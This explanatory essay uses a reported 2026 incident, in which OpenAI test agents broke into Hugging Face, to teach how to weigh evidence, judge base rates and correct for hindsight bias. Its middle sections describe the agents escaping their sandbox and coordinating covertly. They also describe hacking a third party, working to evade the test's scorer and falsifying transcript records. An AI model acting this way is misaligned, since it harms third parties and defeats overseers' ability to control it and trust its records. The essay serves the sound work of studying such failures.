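# Analysing a past AI incident: hindsight bias, selection bias and what one case can show

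## What a retrospective is asked to show, and the incident used as the example

A retrospective is an analysis of a past event by people who know how it ended. Companies, journalists, regulators and researchers write retrospectives of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits people had set for it. Many recent incidents involve AI agents, which are AI models that use tools (running code, browsing, sending messages) over many steps to complete a task, so their errors can affect people well beyond the person who started them. People read retrospectives mostly to learn whether similar systems will fail in the same way and which forecasters to listen to next time. A single event is weaker evidence on both questions than it seems, partly because the writer knows the ending and partly because hardly anybody writes up the runs in which nothing went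 wrong.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good case to work through because outsiders investigated it in detail and its lessons were disputed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking an internal test of their hacking ability. Within days, commentators on opposing sides had claimed the incident as proof of their views.

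Some concluded that AI safety writers had predicted the incident. In the Inquirer's *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment*, Associated Press reporters described it as vindicating researchers who had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, called the break-in a "textbook-perfect example" and thought it bore out the reasoning in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast he helped write. *AI 2027* argued that companies would go on to train models to finish tasks, that this training would instil goals tied to success, and that models would then pursue success in ways nobody intended. This was a response to critics of AI safety, who had argued that language models only imitate human text and so have no goals to pursue.

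Others saw only a badly built test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI systems attack software. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, therefore thought that a system attacking software revealed nothing new, and that the real problem was "OpenAI's sloppiness" in restricting it too little. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, compared the models to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs to the park because somebody left the garden gate open. Nobody, Buckley argued, would say that the dog had gone rogue. Users of the social network Bluesky told Casey Newton that the whole affair was marketing. Newton rejected this view in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, arguing that OpenAI had lost control of its models and had failed to notice for days.

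Alexander and Newport disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Alexander's own list of mitigating factors includes the hacking test, the reduced safeguards and the possibility that OpenAI botched the test environment, which is most of Newport's case. Newport accepts that the model came up with an odd plan and that the software around it carried out the plan. Part of the dispute is about what "rogue" means. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that the agent had gone rogue, while Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that it had. Hobbhahn meant only that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended.

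Newport and Alexander draw different conclusions from the incident. Newport attributes it to a careless company and, from that, predicts that most people have little to worry about. Alexander sees a resemblance between the event and an argument in *AI 2027*, and uses it to judge whose theory of AI was right. Both inferences may be correct, but they go beyond the facts of the incident.

### Four questions inside one claim

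Someone who says of an incident "this is what they predicted" or "this was only a bad test" is usually answering four questions at once: what happened, why it happened, whose predictions it supports, and how common such events are.

Establishing what happened means reading logs, transcripts, messages and dated statements, and the reader should, if possible, have no stake in the result. This is harder than it sounds, because such a reading can take time. All the commentators above wrote in July, before the outside investigation of the agents' behaviour appeared on 26 August.

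To learn why an incident happened, an analyst needs to compare what each rival explanation would lead us to expect or, better, compare repeated runs with one condition changed, such as switching on the usual safeguards or using only solvable tasks. Records alone rarely settle the matter, since an event can have several causes and need all of them. Buckley's dog reaches the park because the gate is open and because it is the sort of dog that keeps going after the ball, so blaming the gate doesn't rule out the dog's habits as another cause.

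Judging whose predictions the event supports requires dated texts written before it, not memory, and their wording must be definite enough that some other outcome would have counted against them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July without knowing whose AI had attacked it, matched the intrusion to a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", by which it meant an attacker using an AI agent as a weapon. A week later, commentators matched the same intrusion to a different forecast, in which an agent oversteps its limits while pursuing an assigned task and there is no human attacker. The event seemed to confirm two very different forecasts within eight days, which is a reason to be wary of confirmations based on a general likeness. Some people who had thought hard about the subject did not expect the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside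 investigators, expressed her surprise in the title of a post about it on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

Estimating how common such events are requires knowing both how many have occurred and how much use could have produced them. Public discussion has offered, at best, a count of the events. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, that he expected more incidents of this type because AI models are unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable. He deduced this from a theory about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, made a claim closer to a measurement when he told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that recent models show far higher rates of misalignment (behaviour that their developers or users did not intend) than earlier ones. But that claim needs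 support from tests on many models, and the Hugging Face incident provides little evidence for or against it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents in testing on more than 80 occasions, while it had made 27 public. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Even if the figure is right, it comes without the total number of test runs, so it does not give a rate. Eighty occasions in a thousand runs would suggest agents that are much harder to control than eighty in a hundred million.

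### The incident

ExploitGym is a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do. On 8 July 2026, it began runs that launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended each agent to work alone in a sealed-off computing environment without open internet access.

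*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, and their inquiry covered mainly the week of the attack. About 1,200 of the agents made contact on an improvised message board and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

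Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents still looked for a way to pass. In its first statement, OpenAI said the purpose of the break-in was to obtain the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about how the scoring worked.

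Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, reporting access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It could not yet name the AI model responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July. In September, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked the break-in as the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI had identified from its models, so the best-documented case is also an extreme one.

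### Prior, likelihood, base rate and exposure

Weighing such an event requires a few terms from statistics, which can be explained using a smoke alarm that has gone off once. A household hears its alarm one evening, and either the house is on fire or somebody has burnt the toast.

The prior probability of an explanation is how probable it was before the evidence came in. Suppose that a home like this one has a fire on 1 evening in 10,000. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if a given explanation is true. Suppose that the alarm sounds on 95% of the evenings with a fire, and on 0.1% of the evenings without one, mostly because of toast. The alarm is then 950 times as probable with a fire as without (0.95 divided by 0.001), and this quotient is the likelihood ratio. To combine the two, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

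(1 : 9,999) × 950 = 950 : 9,999, or roughly 1 : 10.5

The alarm has raised the probability of a fire from 0.01% to about 9%, but burnt toast is still about ten times as likely. The household should still check the kitchen, because looking takes little effort and a fire could do great harm. After an AI incident, as after an alarm, deciding how to respond is a separate question from deciding what probably happened.

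If the alarm sounded just as often on evenings without a fire, the ratio would be 1 and the household would have learnt nothing from it. Alexander and Newport disagree partly about a ratio of this sort, because a model inclined to cheat and a badly sealed test would each make a break-in more probable. Two people with different priors can also hear the same alarm, reason without error and reach very different conclusions. A family that lives above a chip shop, for example, should start with a different prior probability of fire.

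The household still can't tell from this how often its alarm will go off. For that it needs a base rate, which is how often an event occurs in a stated population per stated unit of use, such as false alarms per year among alarms of this make. Calculating a base rate requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use in which the event could have occurred. Suppose one alarm has rung once in its first week and another has rung once in ten years. Dividing rings by time gives 52 rings a year for the first and 0.1 a year for the second, though both figures are very rough because each is based on a single ring.

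The prior in the fire example was easy to set because it was a base rate, which a fire service or an insurer could supply from records of many homes. Nobody has published a comparable rate for AI agents that break out of a test, so the prior has to be a judgement, and an analyst should state it openly so that others can substitute their own.

Exposure is also hard to measure, even in the Hugging Face incident, where investigators counted with some care. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board, but less than 4% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Both fractions are correct, so someone could cite the first to alarm readers or the second to reassure them. Neither gives the rate among agents that businesses and private users run every day with the normal safeguards on, which is the population most readers of the news were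 worried about.

These distinctions set the order of work. An analyst settles the facts first, because an explanation of something that did not happen is worthless. Knowing the outcome biases every later judgement, so the analyst needs a safeguard against hindsight before reading the old predictions. After reading them in their original wording, the analyst can ask how far the event favours one explanation over another, and then how this event, out of all those that took place, came to public notice. The analyst needs those answers before asking whether the case yields a failure rate, how somebody could measure one for agents in ordinary use, and which other systems its lessons apply to.

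## Establishing what happened before judging what it shows

A factual record of an AI incident needs a dated timeline, a source and level of confidence for each entry, and a list of what the investigators could not see. Even the dates can be confusing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* put the start of the Hugging Face incident at 9 July, when the agents began to break out of their test environment. Wijk and colleagues give the start of the test runs as 8 July in one passage and 7 July in others. OpenAI set 26 June as the first date for Wijk and colleagues' inquiry, and in a conference talk it traced the agents' use of unauthorised message boards back to May. The first transcript begins at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, which settles the discrepancy between 7 and 8 July, and the other dates belong to different events. A timeline can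 avoid this confusion by naming the event beside every date and using one time zone.

The table below rates confidence in the accounts of some of the main events. Confidence is high where two separately kept records agree. It is medium where there is a single record, or an admission that harms the party making it, and low where the only support is an assurance from a party with a stake in the matter. A low rating doesn't mean the entry is false. Several entries concern Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents could install as needed. The agents turned it into a message board by creating folders whose names were the messages.

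| Date (UTC) | Event | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to Artifactory | OpenAI's statement and one transcript | Medium; nobody outside OpenAI checked whether this was the first time |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erases the messages on the old one | OpenAI's assurance | Low |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent opens the channel that becomes the main message board | Transcripts and board entries | High, though the hour is a reconstruction |
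| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds two working Hugging Face credentials on the internet | Transcripts and board entries | High |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Transcripts and the companies' timelines | High |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment | Transcripts and a fall in board activity | High for the event; the cause is unknown |
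| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | Hugging Face's report and transcripts | High |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI's admission | Medium; outside the investigators' dates |

Analysts also need to check what a number counts and how it was produced. The figure of about 700 attackers is an estimate of how many agents helped with the attack, and it came from an AI model that searched every transcript for signs of participation. It includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking online for leaked credentials, so the number that got into Hugging Face's systems may be smaller.

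### How the outside investigators worked

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to its premises for two days at the end of July, then again on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. By the end they had two main bodies of evidence. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files, which came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files once reassembled. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

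To measure how much of the activity these records covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by searching for agents that had used the board. When the investigators ran the test again, they could match 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. Some transcripts had gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, these figures could be off by a few points, but the change from 30% is too large to be chance.

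The same test would work in many other investigations, provided there are two records of the same events. It detects when a company has, deliberately or not, handed over an unrepresentative part of what it holds. Here it also showed that the first two drafts of the report relied on less than half of the evidence.

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. These AI analysts searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, and picked out extracts for the investigators to read. Wijk and colleagues called the analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented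 differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

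Wijk told reporters that the main fault of the AI analysts was that they were "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no instance of this. A different company's model might have shared fewer of Sol's habits. But the investigators could not have covered this much material in the time without AI help, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller sample read by people.

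Some of the evidence was also false. On 9 July the agents worked out how to insert invented text into the recorded output of a command. By 11 July they could replace the command itself, so that the transcript showed one instruction while the computer carried out another. In one test, a command that should have printed REAL appeared in the transcript with the output SPOOFTEST. Wijk and colleagues found clear falsifications of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and thought the true share was somewhat higher because their search had missed some known cases.

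That figure counts transcripts with at least one falsified entry, and most of the entries in those transcripts were presumably genuine. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. Setting one up also left traces in the transcript, and the agents seemed to have no interest in disguising their written reasoning. These points are a fair reason to trust the main outline of events, but they are weaker support for the claim that no agent hid anything more serious, because a more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

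### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI set the dates of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test had contributed. Three matters that METR had wanted such investigations to cover were out of scope:

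- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and what would correct it.

By agreement, the most thorough account of the incident omits matters that a reader would ask about to find out whether other agents will behave like this. It also excludes the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

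Other gaps came from limited access to evidence. The investigators could not repeat the test with one condition changed because they could not run the internal research model behind most of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it even to its own researchers. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July and none from the days after 13 July. Some agents had also exchanged files outside the main message board, although the transcripts suggested this was a small share of the traffic.

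Such a list is useful because "the investigators found no evidence of X" can mean either that they searched and found none or that they had no records to search. They found no case of an agent alerting a human, which is some evidence that it didn't happen, since they searched nearly all the relevant transcripts for it. Their report also has no evidence that the agents altered old log entries between 14 and 19 July, but they had no transcripts from those days, so this absence shouldn't change a reader's mind about whether the agents did so.

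### How the account of motive changed

The agents' own messages are evidence that the break-in was not an attempt to steal the test's answers, though OpenAI, Hugging Face and most of the press thought in July that it was. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out the formula behind the hidden strings that served as proof of success, so they could produce the answer to any task in ExploitGym without stealing it.

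They did not rely on these answers, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its string by the wrong route. Most of their later effort went into getting round this scorer. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the string.

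The July account was reasonable given what people could see at the time. Hugging Face's investigators had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and the only customer data the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer might well have opened the same files. Telling the two apart required the agents' reasoning and messages, which OpenAI held. Anyone who infers a motive from the victim's records alone is likely to have this problem.

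The newer account deserves medium confidence. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, and they relied on AI analysts to find many of the relevant passages. The agents also had other motives. One that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs under test, which would have let it swap in easier programs. Many agents joined partly because others had asked for help.

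Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post about her surprise lists five things she got badly wrong at the start. The list is useful because people rarely write down their mistaken first impressions. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had spawned several helpers, but she found about 1,200 separate agents in contact. She had taken reports that agents were "leaving notes" for a garbled description of something routine, but she found several working message channels. She had wrongly believed the story about stolen answers. She had not foreseen how readily agents would risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. She had also not expected serious attempts to falsify records, which the team discovered only on its second-to-last day.

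Some of these corrections are better supported than others. The number of agents and the volume of messages come from large records that the investigators could check in several ways. The evidence that agents were ready to make sacrifices for other agents comes more from individual episodes that AI analysts selected and summarised, and Wijk and colleagues worried that those analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Still, Cotra, a specialist with better access than almost anyone outside OpenAI, began with a picture that was wrong in five major respects, and commentators who wrote in July had less information than she did.

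Anyone who has scored predictions against the first account of an incident should score them again when that account changes. Suppose one forecaster predicted that agents would steal the answers to a test, and another that agents would tamper with how a test is scored. On the July account, the first was right and the second had no support. On the August account, the second looks much better and the first was at most partly right. A third forecaster, who predicted only that agents would cheat, is right on both accounts, partly because the prediction was so loose.

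The rescoring has to cover every prediction in the original comparison, because analysts will be tempted to revisit only the failures of forecasters they like. Analysts can also write beside each score the date of the account it relies on, so readers can see which scores are out of date.

### Who controls the inquiry

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty extracts, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and withheld some details of how the internal research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

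Critics thought this was too much control. The Indian Express reported that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told reporters the inquiry had covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected commercial secrecy as a justification. She said outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

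The investigators accepted part of the criticism. Their work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage others from calling in outsiders. In a footnote they admitted that these considerations had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But they stood by their findings and argued that it was very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, while the company was still investigating. They took no payment apart from the computing credits.

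The record of the six days supports the case for access. Without that access, the public would probably still believe that the agents were trying to get the answers, and might not know about the falsified transcripts. But both return visits were at OpenAI's invitation. If the inquiry had ended after the two days first planned, it would have missed the falsifications and most of the relevant transcripts.

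OpenAI's control also affects some conclusions more than others. The published findings embarrassed the company, so its power to redact is unlikely to explain them. The report's omissions call for more caution, particularly on training, where OpenAI's redactions and the agreed scope both limit what it covers.

An air accident investigator starts from a much stronger position. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for accident investigations, the investigating authority is independent and has unrestricted control over how it conducts the investigation. Its lead investigator must have unhampered access to the wreckage and flight recorders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter the site, copy records, test parts of the aircraft and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise and may comment on the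 evidence, but they do not choose the questions or edit the findings. Some evidence still stays confidential. The Board's investigators listen to cockpit voice recordings, for example, but the Board may not publish them.

In the Hugging Face incident, these powers would have let the investigators follow the agents' activity past 13 July, examine how the internal research model was trained, and insist on running it under controlled conditions. The comparison with aviation is limited because a crashed aircraft is usually one of many built to the same public standard, whereas an unreleased model may be a trade secret and a dangerous tool. That is a reason to use secure facilities and vetted investigators, but it doesn't obviously justify letting the company under investigation set the scope.

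METR had proposed a standard for such investigations in July, before its own began. As The Decoder described it, a report should record which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It should establish whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further. To trace the cause, it should then establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. It should also assess whether the planned remedies would work. METR wanted outsiders to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggested experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation might take weeks or months.

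The Hugging Face case suggests that a report should also include the result of a completeness test like the one above, identify the findings that depend on AI analysts, and give the exact number of runs. Wijk and colleagues could not give that number because OpenAI redacted some of the quantities.

Wider inquiries began in the autumn. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in October, before the state sued the company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. METR and Redwood had no such power to compel disclosure. But the state alleged that OpenAI had replied with little beyond public material and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over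 Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

On 16 November, the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, which is more than the August investigators had. The redaction terms also look better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted the terms agreed with one assessor, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)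 pointed out that OpenAI can still withhold material on security or commercial grounds and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to.

These assessments cover the training and internal use of OpenAI's models and the safeguards around them, so they are not a second inquiry into the July attack. The August account of the agents' motive remains the best available, but it has not fully replaced the earlier one. In its November coverage of the lawsuit, IBTimes UK still reported Hugging Face's belief that the agents were seeking the test's models, datasets and reference solutions.

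## Hindsight bias: how knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Even a complete and accurate record of an incident can mislead readers, because they know how it ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more foreseeable or inevitable than it seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. A commentator who claims that anybody could have seen the Hugging Face break-in coming may be showing hindsight bias. One who accepts that it was hard to foresee, but still thinks worse of OpenAI's decisions because a break-in followed, would be showing outcome bias.

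### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the account. These are the average estimates from one group of students:

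| Outcome | Readers given no ending | Readers given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

People who were told an ending thought it had been more likely than people who weren't told one, whichever ending it was. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, which allowed 24 such comparisons, and the estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the readers who knew an ending called it certain. Most still thought things could have gone otherwise, but they gave the other outcomes less of a chance.

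The readers also disagreed about which facts mattered. They rated the relevance of every fact in the account on a seven-point scale, including the fact that British officers had learnt caution only after some sharp defeats. Readers who did not know the ending gave this fact 4.28 on average, those who read of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. This may be the more troubling result for anyone analysing an incident, because an analyst picks out the relevant entries from a long record before estimating any probabilities, and knowing the ending has already affected that choice.

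In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early research, Fischhoff traced his interest in the subject partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Critics had blamed the American naval commander for missing signals of the attack. Wohlstetter showed that those signals were hard to pick out among many others that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing.

A reader could reasonably treat the ending as useful information, so Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than people who did not know. When he asked a further group to guess the answers of students who did not know the ending, the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8. People could not set the outcome aside when asked to, and they assumed that others who did not know it would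 have judged it much as they did. A reviewer who asks why the staff on duty failed to notice something also knows the outcome, and may make the same mistakes.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their estimates. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, which is close to chance.

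The distortion seemed to grow with time. It affected 67% of the students who had made their forecasts two weeks earlier and 84% of those who had made them three to six months earlier, although this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fischhoff and Beyth pointed out that misremembering a forecast can leave the forecaster unprepared for later events. Suppose she gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen, and remembers having said 50%. She resolves to prepare for anything with a 50% chance, so she is unprepared again when another event she rated at 30% happens.

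### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

People who say that they knew it all along may be making any of several claims. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguished three components of the bias:

- distorted memory ("I said it would happen")
- inevitability ("It had to happen")
- foreseeability ("I knew it would happen").

Roese and Vohs admitted that the evidence for separating memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability was still thin. But the distinction is useful in practice because an analyst has to check each one differently. A dated document can settle what somebody said. Testing whether an outcome was inevitable means asking what else could have followed from the same starting point. Assessing whether it was foreseeable requires knowing what information a particular person had at the time.

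Roese and Vohs reported that hindsight bias grows when people find a simple causal explanation for an outcome, and that even a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias if people manage to explain the surprise. Within days of the Hugging Face incident, commentators had two such explanations, one about models trained to pursue success and the other about a careless company. Either may be true, but once someone accepts one of them, the break-in will probably look more predictable than it did to them in June.

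People's interests also affect the bias. Findings are mixed on whether bad outcomes increase or reduce it, and Roese and Vohs suggested that the effect depends on who was in control. People responsible for a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes their judgement look good. In its technical report, OpenAI described the incident as an "outlier scenario" arising from an unexpected combination of events, while many outside commentators thought it had been coming for years. This is the pattern one would expect from self-interest, but it doesn't show which side was right.

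Being proved right also raises people's opinion of their own skill. In an experiment by Bradfield and Wells (2005), described by Roese and Vohs, participants watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had gone on to have an affair. Those told they had guessed correctly were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and that the video supported their guess. They also rated themselves as better judges of people in general. Someone whose prediction about AI has just come true will probably feel a similar boost in confidence, even if they were partly lucky.

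### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. With a d of 0.5, the average person in one group gives a higher answer than about 69% of people in the other. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies of hindsight bias and found an effect equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. In a master's thesis, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, Gordon (2014) described the first effect as small though persistent and the second as small to medium.

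Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people tried to ignore the outcome, have given conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found a d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. When they combined all their comparisons, d was 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its wording and subject are so close to the Brazilian study's that the two may report the same data.

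*Hindsight Bias Around the World*, an earlier online experiment with 225 people on four continents, found a large bias everywhere except among the German and Dutch participants, who showed none. The experimenters thought that something about the materials or the participants might explain this. The evidence as a whole suggests that hindsight bias is real and usually modest, but that its size varies too much for a fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every judgement made after the event.

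Hindsight bias is probably worse in judgements of AI incidents, because people mostly hold inquiries into events that were both unexpected and bad. Gordon found some support for the view that each of these features strengthens the bias. Gordon also argued, plausibly but without measuring it, that the bias should be stronger in public life than in the laboratory, because people outside the laboratory have reputations to protect.

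Expertise offers little reliable protection against hindsight bias. The 1991 review found less bias among experts, but the 2004 review, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Arkes and colleagues (1981) gave 75 physicians the case history of a man with painful, swollen joints and asked them to estimate the probability of four diagnoses. Some physicians were first told that one of the diagnoses was correct. This made no clear difference when the diagnosis already seemed likely, but when it seemed unlikely, they rated it two to three times as probable as physicians who had not been told. Experts may therefore be least prone to hindsight bias in routine cases, which seldom lead to an inquiry.

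A modest shift matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) described a city deciding whether to pay somebody to watch a drawbridge, because a blockage there could cause a flood. They told participants that the city should take this precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. About a quarter of the participants who judged in advance thought the precaution was necessary. A second group was given the same facts about what the city knew, but also learnt that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57% found the city negligent, according to a discussion of the study under *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

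### When learning from the outcome is reasonable

Some of what looks like hindsight bias is ordinary learning. If something has happened, that is evidence that it was likely, so a sensible person should often raise the estimate. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Somebody draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two red and two blue, so the best estimate of the chance of blue is 50%. The fifth ball is blue. If all proportions seemed equally likely at the start, the standard calculation adds one to the number of blue balls drawn and two to the total number of draws:

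Before the fifth draw: (2 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 50%

After the fifth draw: (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = about 57%

The person drawing the balls has learnt something and should now say 57%. Fischhoff accepted that his first experiment could not rule out this kind of learning, since nobody knows the correct probability of a British victory in Nepal. The false endings do not rule it out either, because the readers had no reason to doubt them.

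But learning does not explain the other results. If the person drawing the balls says she thought 57% before the fifth draw, she is mistaken, and a note made at the time would show it. The students who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips made this error. So did those who tried to answer as if they did not know the ending but were influenced by it.

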